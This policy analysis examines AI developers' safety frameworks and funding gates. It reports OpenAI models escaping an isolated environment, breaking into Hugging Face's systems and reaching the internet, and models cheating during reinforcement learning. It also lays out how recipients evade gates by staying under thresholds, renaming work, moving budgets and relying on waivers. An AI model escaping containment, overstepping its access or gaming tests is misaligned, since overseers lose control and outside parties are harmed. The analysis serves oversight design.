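Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive as they studied it. They think Anthropic was unlikely to pause anyway, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. If Anthropic had left the promise in place and relied on the footnote, it would have had a reason to argue that each new model added little risk, whether or not that was true. Williams and Freund also value the Risk Reports because they cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. No other developer reports on its internal models in a structured way.

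Williams and Freund mainly worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Breaking a public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, whereas a report that admits the risk is too high and defends the release anyway would probably attract less attention. Many companies copied Anthropic's original policy, and they might now weaken their own without adding anything in return. The new arrangement relies heavily on self-reporting, since Anthropic sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to withhold. Williams and Freund suggest commitments that Anthropic could have made alone without much difficulty, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing very capable models.

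Within six months, OpenAI stopped some training without waiting for anyone else. That weakens the case for dropping the promise, which is strongest if no leading developer would have stopped while its competitors continued. OpenAI's pauses were short, and Anthropic was worried about much longer ones, but they suggest that a leading company can tolerate a pause of at least a few weeks.

### OpenAI's stops and restarts in 2026

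In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A few weeks later, OpenAI's tests raised concerns about Astra, a separate model it had not yet released. Over the next three months, the company made decisions about both problems.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
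| July | Stopped some research uses of its frontier models and began a two-week pause in training | The Hugging Face incident |
| August 7 | Paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules | It couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical |
| August 18 | Kept its largest planned training run on hold | It wanted more evidence of safe behaviour |
| August 28 | Restarted that run | New security requirements were in place |
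| September 1 | Declared Astra Critical and its safeguards sufficient for release | Further tests |
| Late September | Paused training of its most capable models again | A model had reached the internet during training |
| September 28 | Delayed a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra | It fell short of the company's safety standard |
| October 1 | Resumed training | Additional safeguards |

The two-week pause applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. This training makes models better at long tasks such as writing software, but it can reward a model for cheating or for getting around an obstacle it should respect. The pause covered the newest models meant for release, so OpenAI could keep selling the ones it already had. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that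 the new security work had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at each word or word fragment it produces, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems that examine the model's reasoning and actions. If an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, whereas a weapons program usually continues when its design is in doubt.

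OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds an overhead of 20% of the computing power being monitored. That is not 20% of all the company's computing power, because the rule doesn't cover every use of its models.

The second pause came after OpenAI had restarted its largest run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the company announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI later gave a different immediate cause, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. An internal research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access from a supposedly isolated environment. OpenAI resumed training less than a week after announcing the pause but did not tell the public until October 23.

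OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, not its training. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI's researchers were worried about what it might do without permission. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington, so OpenAI had political as well as technical reasons to look careful.

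### The evidence for restarting, and who judged it

OpenAI's leaders wrote the new security requirements in August, decided that the company had met them, and restarted the largest run. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for releasing Astra in more detail than the evidence for restarting that run.

In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful requests from people trying to trick it, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of getting past Astra's refusals at least once, and would almost always succeed against Sol. The actual risk should be lower, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and bans abusive users. Still, the release depended on several imperfect safeguards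 working together.

Another test imitated the July incident by giving the models extremely hard hacking exercises and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is more reassuring if researchers ran many tests, since zero attempts in 100 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 3%. A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would elsewhere.

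The events of September are evidence that the August requirements were too weak, at least for isolation. OpenAI had tightened security across its research environments, but a model reached the internet again within a month of the restart. Its investigators then used AI agents to search for similar gaps. Almost all the remaining services connected to the training environment, such as logging and identity checks, had flaws that gave limited internet access, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026).

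For the October restart, OpenAI patched these flaws and barred frontier models from the internet during training. It will keep the ban until it judges that its safeguards are good enough. The ban is easier to check than a claim about how a model will behave, because a tester can try to reach the internet from inside the training environment. On October 22, three weeks after training restarted, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, KSL reports.

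OpenAI says its Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review of the July incident. In 2025, two state attorneys general made the company keep this committee, with the power to halt a release. But OpenAI's posts of August 7, August 18 and September 1 attribute every decision to the company and do not mention the committee. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* points out that there was no outside referee.

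### Did the rule or the incident cause the stops?

The August 7 decision is the best evidence for the rule. OpenAI had only early results and could have kept testing Astra until it had firmer ones. Instead, because it couldn't exclude the Critical level, it paused the work that fell short of its stricter security rules and published the finding within a day of reaching it. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the framework required the slowdown. This may also have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed one of its own models over cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

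OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face incident. That pause and the second one, in September, both came after a model had escaped from its test or training environment, and the rule does not explain either pause. The framework might have applied earlier, since the July models had broken into another company's systems on their own. The founder of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading those models had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this.

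The framework also left gaps in OpenAI's internal safeguards. Before July, OpenAI mainly monitored the uses of its models that it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every training run or test in which a model could use tools. The models that broke into Hugging Face were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had expected the isolated environment to contain them. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident.

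Months before the incident, two employees emailed top executives to warn them about the security of the tests and were ignored, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. A warning from staff didn't count as a trigger under the rule, so the release date took priority.

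It is hard to know how strictly OpenAI would have applied the framework on August 7 without the July incident. In June 2025, when its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, it announced more testing and stronger safeguards but no pause in training. The comparison is imperfect because High is a less serious level, but the incident probably made it much easier for managers to accept a delay. In August, the company began rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

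Other developers did not follow with their own pauses. Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Google DeepMind does not appear to have publicly announced a comparable stop. Under its policy, the company makes a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. That plan could apparently include a pause but doesn't have to.

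### Safety cases for training

A threshold rule lets training continue unless a test finds something dangerous. A rule can instead require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer has to make this case before going ahead, so the unclear results that troubled Anthropic would count against continuing.

Engineers in other dangerous industries have long used safety cases (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) went further and said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases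 as an "aspirational north star", because AI models change too much between generations for the rigour expected of an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines would make the safety documents harder to fake than a checklist. 卜 describes the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site. The training team has to argue that its methods discourage bad behaviour, that the isolated environment will hold, and that monitors will catch what gets through. Another employee then looks for holes in the argument and writes a dissenting report, to which the team must reply. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. The run stops automatically if nobody answers a high-priority alert in time.

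Individual vetoes can raise w, the chance that the gatekeeper withholds permission after a failure. Suppose three leaders each have a 30% chance of objecting to a weak safety case. If they decide independently, at least one will object about 66% of the time, but a majority will object only about 22% of the time. The real gain would be smaller because the leaders face pressure from the same chief executive, deadlines and shareholders. The guidelines are meant to offset that pressure by holding the leader responsible for a run accountable for its safety in performance reviews.

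OpenAI published these guidelines a month after restarting its largest run and three days before resuming training in October. It was still introducing them at the time and does not appear to have published a finished safety case for either restart. Under the guidelines, though, OpenAI should give auditors enough access to check the argument, so someone outside the training team could find out whether the evidence is real.

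A dissenting report is useful only if its author feels free to dissent. In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety-case program, and Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the July incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's oversight bodies that employees no longer knew which discussions with outside experts could get them fired. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Even if OpenAI is right about the facts, staff who don't know what they are allowed to discuss may write milder reports.

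Safety cases for AI also face a deeper objection. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system they are responsible for and describing the conditions in which it will operate. For a train's brakes, they can list the track, the weather and the loads. An AI model that finds a way out of its test environment has changed those conditions itself. Long argues that applying these methods to advanced AI requires answers to unsolved scientific questions about how such systems behave. A safety case for one training run could avoid some of these questions by relying on isolation instead of predictions about behaviour, but it would then depend on the isolation holding, and isolation failed in both July and September.

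### Limits that competitors would share

Anthropic dropped its promise mainly because competitors would carry on, a reason that a shared limit would remove. On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human abilities. At each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before going further, and the limits would change as confidence in safety grew. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal doesn't specify where the limit would be or how a developer would pass.

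OpenAI suggested using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage piece by piece and records the probability it gave to each piece that actually came next. For n pieces:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives the next three pieces of text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would be a minimum score. Perplexity takes little computation to measure, works on almost any text, and changes gradually as models improve, whereas one version of a model can fail an exam and the next can pass it.

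Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in the company's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that it would push developers towards reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI had paused. Such training can make a model much better at tasks like hacking without making it better at predicting text.

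A perplexity score can easily mislead because it depends on how the model divides text. Suppose two models give a whole passage a probability of 1/4,096. If one divides it into six pieces, its perplexity is 4. If the other divides it into four longer pieces, its perplexity is 8, although its prediction was equally good. A developer close to the limit could therefore make its model appear less capable by changing how it splits words. Measuring per character instead of per piece would fix this problem, but a developer could still make its model worse at predicting the kinds of text in the test while keeping the skills that customers pay for.

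A shared limit may also break antitrust law, because it is an agreement among competitors to hold back their products. On September 18, before the proposal, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

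Companies could avoid much of this problem if Congress set the limit, because each would then be obeying a law rather than making a deal with its competitors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei also wants the law to require embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's, and says Anthropic has begun working with some. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise calls for developers to act together with government support. An embedded evaluator could have examined OpenAI's isolated environment before August 28, when the company alone decided it was safe to restart.

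## How gates are evaded and what closes each route

An embedded evaluator makes paper compliance harder because someone other than the developer looks at the evidence. But a recipient can still evade the gate in other ways. It can avoid the condition by staying just under a threshold or by redefining the work so that the condition doesn't apply. It can replace the withheld resource with money from another budget. It can also make the gatekeeper less likely to refuse, by asking for waivers until they become routine or by spending so much before the review that a refusal looks wasteful.

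### Contracts that stop just short of a limit

Many rules apply only to projects above a certain size. This spares small projects the paperwork, but it also gives anyone near the limit a reason to stay below it, as Nvidia did when it designed chips for China. A single case like Nvidia's is easy to see, but when thousands of officials make similar choices, researchers have to check the data for an unusual number of projects just below the limit.

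The Czech Republic created such a limit in July 2006. Until then, public bodies had to let any qualified firm compete for contracts covered by the procurement law. Afterwards, officials who expected a construction job to cost less than 20 million koruna (about $1 million) could restrict bidding to five or more firms of their choice. The agency's own engineers estimated the cost, and nobody strictly enforced a standard for doing so. The winning bid could also exceed the estimate.

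Palguta and Pertold (2017) investigated whether officials were adjusting these estimates to stay under the limit. Palguta (2016) gives the details in a dissertation that includes a version of the study, based on more than 45,000 contracts from 2005 to 2010. The researchers sorted construction contracts by estimated value into bins 250,000 koruna wide and counted the contracts in each bin. They then fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the three bins just below the limit. The curve shows roughly how many contracts those bins would have held if the limit had made no difference. They measured clustering as:

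b = (actual contracts in the three bins − expected contracts) ÷ average expected contracts per bin

For construction, the three bins just below the limit held 581 more contracts than the curve predicted, and b was about 9.4. This implies a prediction of about 62 contracts per bin, or 186 in total, so the actual number was about four times the prediction. Clustering was weaker for services (b = 3.0) and goods (b = 2.0). Goods are probably harder to misprice because anyone can look up the price of a computer.

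The smooth curve could exaggerate the effect because officials like round numbers such as 20 million. Palguta and Pertold therefore also compared the contracts with those from before the reform, when officials liked round numbers just as much but had no limit to avoid. By this stricter method, the number of construction contracts in the last bin below the limit still rose by 156%. The cluster also stayed at 20 million until 2010 while construction prices changed, so it probably didn't reflect a real need for buildings of a particular size.

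The excess across construction, services and goods was 1,364 contracts, or 11% of those awarded through the simpler procedure. The share of construction contracts just below the limit that went to firms with anonymous owners roughly tripled, a rise of about three percentage points. These firms' prices, relative to the estimates, were about nine points higher than those of firms with traceable owners. This is suspicious but doesn't prove corruption. Some officials may have slightly lowered an estimate to hire a builder they trusted, and the data don't cover the quality of the work.

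Moving the limit doesn't remove the incentive to stay just below it. The Czech government halved its limit in 2012 and raised it to 50 million koruna in 2016. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) found contracts concentrated just below the limits both before and after the reforms. Tighter limits lowered final prices, but not for contracts that went to politically connected firms. Who runs the agency may matter more. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues) found substantial manipulation in Italian administrations led by appointed officials but none in those led by elected ones.

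A funder can count related projects as one, so that splitting a large project doesn't bring it under the limit. Czech buyers must do this for small contracts, and breaking the rule can cost them up to 100% of a subsidy, according to the law firm ARROWS's *How to manage small-scale public procurement risks under Czech law*. A funder could also inspect a random sample of projects just under its limit, and apply the full conditions to any project that later grows past it. Honest projects that happen to fall just under the limit would then face extra scrutiny.

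AI funders couldn't rely on the statistical test itself, because it needs thousands of cases. If only 20 training runs a year come close to a computing limit, a histogram will show very little, and someone will have to examine each run.

### Changing what the work is called

A recipient that can't shrink its project can argue that the project belongs in a different category. Virologists and their funders have disagreed about which experiments the pathogen rules cover, and a developer can avoid declaring that its model has crossed a capability threshold.

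Congress itself reclassified some projects in 2003, when it ended Total Information Awareness (TIA), a data-mining program meant to predict terrorist attacks from government databases and private records such as credit card purchases and travel bookings. Congress had demanded a report on TIA earlier that year. It closed the program's office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but let four of the office's research projects continue at DARPA because it found that they "are not components of TIA", according to the Congressional Record's *Conference Report on H.R. 2658, Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2004* (2003).

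That finding may well have been correct. The projects covered early warning of biological events, war games, and software for processing speech and text in several languages. But one sentence in a legislative report was enough to exempt them, and a more dangerous project could be exempted the same way.

A funder can make evasion harder by basing the condition on what a system does or what data it uses, and by letting someone outside the project decide whether the condition applies. This delays harmless work, as the broad pathogen definition of 2025 did, unless the funder also pays for a quick first screening.

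### The same work on another budget

Some of TIA's most contested research survived because another agency paid for it. The ban Congress passed covered money "in this or any other Act" and applied to any successor program in any part of the federal government. But the same section exempted "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for foreign intelligence on terrorism, described in a classified annex. Agencies could deploy those tools only in operations abroad or in intelligence work aimed wholly at non-US citizens.

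The Advanced Research and Development Activity (ARDA), a research office at the headquarters of the National Security Agency (NSA), took over much of TIA's work. National Journal's *TIA Lives On* (2006) traced two of the most important parts. The consulting firm Hicks & Associates had won a $19 million contract in 2002 to build the prototype that connected TIA's tools. After the ban, one of its executives told subcontractors that "a new sponsor has come forward" and that the project would be called Basketball. Another employee reminded the firm's staff that "TIA has been terminated and should be referenced in that fashion". A later government document described Basketball in the same words as the original contract. The second part, Genoa II, which developed software to help analysts anticipate attacks, was renamed Topsail.

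Congress had acted largely to protect privacy, but its action left much of the surveillance research to continue without the privacy research. ARDA dropped a multimillion-dollar effort to build privacy protections, according to Government Executive's *Two controversial counter-terror programs share parallels* (2006). It also abandoned work on audit trails that would have permanently recorded any abuse by users.

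This may have happened partly because Congress imposed a ban rather than a funding gate. The program couldn't win its money back by meeting a condition, so nobody had a financial reason to keep the privacy work. If Congress had offered to continue the funding once the audit trails worked, the researchers would have had a strong reason to finish them.

The agencies are not solely to blame, since Congress wrote the exemption. *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004) quotes Steven Aftergood, who tracked intelligence policy for the Federation of American Scientists, as saying that the whole action looked "like a shell game". But the cut had some effect. DARPA's office closed, and the head of Cycorp, a contractor, reported an "enormous seven-figure deficit" as a result. By early 2006 Topsail was also running out of money.

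Still, legislators had trouble finding out what had happened to the research. Senator Ron Wyden, who had helped lead the effort to close TIA, asked at a hearing in February 2006 whether its projects had moved to intelligence agencies. The director of national intelligence and the head of the FBI said they didn't know. Michael Hayden, who had recently led the NSA, offered to answer in closed session.

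Weapons programs can switch to the middle tier of acquisition without leaving their department. Whether a project changes acquisition routes or moves to another agency, the countermeasure is to attach the safety conditions to the work instead of the budget line. An agency that takes over a project would then inherit its conditions and have to tell the overseeing committee about the transfer, in secret if necessary.

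Deciding what counts as the same work is difficult. David Jensen, one of TIA's researchers, developed his software partly by identifying authoritative physics authors and predicting which films would earn more than $2 million in their opening weekend. A funding condition would burden physicists and film studios if it applied to every use of such software, but one that applied only to the program's name would not have covered Basketball.

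### Policies that leave the work alone

Sociologists have studied paper compliance since at least 1977, when John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them to. A company with a safety department looks responsible, which helps it attract money and avoid criticism. If the policy gets in the way of daily work, the organisation can keep the policy on paper and let staff carry on as before. Meyer and Rowan called this "decoupling" and expected such organisations to avoid close inspection, since an inspector would notice the gap between policy and practice.

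James Westphal and Edward Zajac tested this idea in 2001 with share buybacks, in which a company uses spare cash to buy its own shares. Investors often welcome buybacks because they stop executives from spending the money on pet projects. Over a six-year period, Westphal and Zajac compared companies that carried out their announced buyback programs with companies that left theirs largely symbolic.

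Decoupling, in this case announcing a buyback and not carrying it out, was more common where top executives had more power over their boards. That matters for AI companies, where the board is often the last check on a release. Decoupling was also more common where leaders had reason to know they could get away with it, either from their own company's experience or through connections to other companies that had done it. This suggests that paper compliance can spread from one company to another. Buybacks are easier to verify than most safety measures, because a company either buys the shares or doesn't. If companies leave promises like these unfulfilled, vaguer promises are probably at greater risk.

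The chemical industry offers a closer parallel to AI safety. After the Bhopal gas disaster of 1984, the main US trade association created Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices for its members. Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members were improving their environmental performance more slowly than comparable non-members. The code had no outside checks or real penalties at the time, so dirty companies could join for the reputation. Membership was therefore a poor sign of improvement, though the study doesn't show that joining made any company worse.

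Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, distinguish this gap between policy and practice from a gap between means and ends, in which an organisation does everything the policy requires but the work doesn't achieve its purpose. An AI developer might run every test in its framework, fix every failure, and still release a dangerous model because the tests measured the wrong thing. The developer changed its work to follow the policy, so this isn't paper compliance. The problem may be harder to fix because an investigator would find nothing hidden. It is also most likely where outsiders can't easily observe results, as in AI safety.

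A gatekeeper can reduce paper compliance by having an outsider test the product itself, without announcing the questions in advance. This costs money and requires the developer to give the outsider access to a valuable model. To close the gap between means and ends, the gatekeeper also has to check whether passing the test predicts safety in actual use. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) urges a similar change in research on corporate responsibility, from asking whether companies carry out their programs to asking what the programs do for society and the environment. For AI, that would mean comparing test scores with later incidents and replacing tests that don't predict them. The results would take months or years, and developers would reasonably complain that the standard kept changing.

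### Waivers that become routine

The Challenger disaster shows how a waiver can become routine. In 1985 hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets. That July, NASA's booster manager imposed a "launch constraint", which meant the shuttle shouldn't fly until engineers had dealt with the problem. The same manager then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and again for Challenger in January 1986. A seal failed on that flight and all seven people on board died. The presidential commission that investigated found that the senior officials responsible for the launch had not known about the constraint or the waivers.

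Six safe flights are weak evidence of safety. If each flight had a 5% chance of disaster, NASA would still complete six in a row about 74% of the time. Yet each safe landing probably made the next waiver look more reasonable. A developer that releases several models under waivers without an incident could be falsely reassured in the same way.

Publishing each waiver would let outsiders count them, and setting an expiry date would force somebody to justify the waiver again. Requiring a second person to approve renewals also helps, since the NASA manager was waiving a constraint that the same manager had imposed. These rules are a burden in real emergencies, when officials have little time to write justifications. A gatekeeper who tightens the rules on waivers should make reclassification equally public, or recipients may switch to reclassifying, as federal agencies apparently did with their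 AI systems.

### Spending before the review

Spending most of the money early can change even a rational gatekeeper's decision. Suppose a government funds a $60 million training run that should produce $80 million in benefits. Reviewers then find an unfixable flaw that they expect to cause $50 million in harm. The government can't recover money already spent, so it should weigh the benefits against only the harm and the remaining cost.

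| Already spent ($ million) | Still to pay ($ million) | Net value of continuing ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | −30 |
| 6 | 54 | −24 |
| 24 | 36 | −6 |
| 48 | 12 | +18 |

The flaw is equally dangerous in every row, but once spending passes $30 million, the government does better by continuing, as it does at $48 million. A recipient that expects a difficult review can therefore improve its chances by buying equipment and running the most expensive work first.

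Managers tend to continue failing projects even when the remaining money would be better spent elsewhere. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) reported experiments in which senior executives decided whether to withdraw a failing new product. The executives showed a strong bias towards keeping it. The experiments also tested five remedies. Neither better information nor asking the executives to set their own stopping rule at launch helped much. The most effective remedies were a stopping rule set in advance by someone else and giving the decision to a new person. The latter worked slightly better, but no remedy removed the bias completely.

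These results are worrying for frontier safety frameworks, which are stopping rules that companies write for themselves. Halting a frontier model is a much bigger decision than a hypothetical product launch, and a company may take its published policy more seriously than an executive takes a rule in an experiment. But a real company is also under much more pressure to continue.

Evidence from real companies is similar. In *Stage-Gate Escalation*, Klingebiel and Esser (2020) examined how the phone maker Sony Ericsson reviewed its projects. Early on, too much was uncertain for anyone to disprove an optimistic business case. Later, staff had better information, but they were concentrating on finishing the product and were less interested in updating the case. When they did lower a forecast, the project got more attention from the organisation, which seems to have made cancellation less likely.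 Klingebiel and Esser found the same pattern at a second company.

McKinsey similarly observes in *Make milestones matter with 'decision gates'* that companies rarely delay or halt funding at ordinary product reviews, although the consultancy is recommending its own alternative. The problem may be worse for new technology. In *Are Really New Product Development Projects Harder to Shut Down?*, Schmidt and Calantone gave managers a series of decisions about an imaginary product and found that they were more committed to a failing project when the product was innovative.

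*Optionality and Selectiveness in Innovation* (Klingebiel and Rammer, 2021) found that companies that drop projects during development tend to commit money in stages, employ managers to oversee the whole set of projects, and reward people for abandoning projects efficiently. They also run more projects at once, so they have other uses for the money and staff. This is a correlation, and these companies may differ in other ways.

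Strict reviews can also kill good projects. *Get fat fast* examines whether stage reviews lead companies to abandon some projects that would have succeeded, focusing on projects whose teams usually underestimate the workload at the start. Safety work on a new kind of model could easily be underestimated in the same way. Liang, in a study of the tendency to push harder as a goal gets closer, argues that even a new decision-maker with a fixed rule may fail in some situations. A gatekeeper should therefore expect more trouble stopping a training run in its last weeks than in its first.

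### A design for a publicly funded training run

Suppose a science ministry wants to give a group of universities $60 million, mostly as time on a public supercomputer, to train a large scientific model. The universities plan to publish the model for anyone to download. The ministry worries that the model might help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer systems, so the grant agreement sets limits on both abilities before any work begins. The design below combines the countermeasures, using illustrative figures.

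**Payment in parts.** The ministry releases $6 million for small trial models, then $18 million, $24 million and $12 million, with a review before each of the last three payments and a fourth before publication. The most demanding test of the partly trained model comes after a total of $24 million has been released because, by the earlier calculation, that is the last review at which stopping a badly flawed run is still the better choice. The drawback is that the reviews cause several interruptions, which might last two or three weeks each.

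The supercomputer accepts the group's jobs only while it has credit, and the credit runs out at each review. If the gatekeeper does nothing, training stops. The group saves the model first so it can later resume where it left off. The ministry pays salaries separately for up to 90 days, because a gatekeeper would be tempted to approve if a refusal would put 40 people out of work the next week. Paying the salaries slightly weakens the threat of a refusal but makes it more believable.

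An official outside the program, at the national audit office, makes each decision. That official did not choose the project, and the audit office gains nothing if the model succeeds. But auditors usually know little about AI, so the office would have to hire people who do, probably at higher salaries than it is used to paying.

**Outside testing.** The gatekeeper chooses a laboratory, which writes new questions for every review and tests the saved model directly. The laboratory publishes its score whatever the result, leaving out details that would help an attacker. At 3% of the grant, testing would cost $1.8 million that the universities would rather spend on training.

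**Published waivers that expire.** The gatekeeper can let training continue after a failed test, but must publish the reason within a week. The waiver lasts 30 days and cannot cover publishing the model. Only a different official can renew it, and only once. This procedure might delay an urgent project by a few days.

The universities have ten days to appeal a refusal to three experts who have no stake in the project. The money stays frozen during the appeal so that the group can't use it to finish training before the experts decide. The experts can order a second test in case the first laboratory made a mistake, but they must combine the results of both tests.

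Combining the results of both tests keeps an appeal from becoming a second chance to pass by luck. The unsafe medicine chatbot described earlier had about a 7% chance of passing a single test by luck. If every failure could be appealed and only the second test counted, its chance of passing would rise to about 13%. If the experts allowed no more than ten dangerous answers across both tests, twice the limit for one, its chance would stay at about 7%.

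### Testing the design against each evasion

| Evasion | What the design does | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Staying under a threshold | Tests every model trained with the grant, whatever its size | A smaller project under a grant program without these conditions |
| Redefining the work | Covers any model built with the grant's computing time | A separate model trained on this model's answers |
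| Moving to another budget | Keeps the saved model on the ministry's machines until the last review | A new run with someone else's money |
| Paper compliance | Has an outside laboratory test the model itself | Dangers that the tests don't measure |
| Routine waivers | Makes every waiver public and temporary | A government willing to change the rules |
| Spending before the review | Puts the hardest test before most of the money is spent | Dangers that appear only late in training |

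The design works best against paper compliance in the narrow sense, because the universities don't produce the test results. It should also prevent a long series of quiet waivers like the one before the Challenger disaster.

It only partly solves the problem of early spending. A model may develop a dangerous ability in the final weeks of training, after the group has spent $48 million, and the gatekeeper will face strong pressure to let the group finish. The ministry can limit the damage by separating training from publication. If most of the expected harm would come from strangers downloading the model, the universities could finish it and keep it on a secure machine for approved researchers. That wouldn't help if the model were dangerous to run at all, as OpenAI's escaped models were.

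Outside testing doesn't close the gap between means and ends either, because the testers may overlook an entire kind of misuse. Using a different laboratory for each review would help a little, since different people overlook different things.

The design fails most clearly when the universities can get the money elsewhere. Paying in parts makes this easier in one respect, because after two payments the group has a partly trained model that cost $24 million, and a private investor could finish it for $36 million instead of paying $60 million for a new one. The design therefore keeps the saved model on the ministry's machines. But the researchers can still leave and start again at a company that accepts none of the conditions, using what they have learned about data and training methods. The ministry could forbid them to work on similar models for a year or two, but many good researchers would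 then refuse the grant.

The government could also move the project, as Congress did when it wrote an exemption into its ban on TIA. If the defence ministry wanted the model, it could take over the funding under a classified budget, and the audit official would have no further say. A law could require the safety conditions to move with the project, but the legislature could repeal that law or add an exception.
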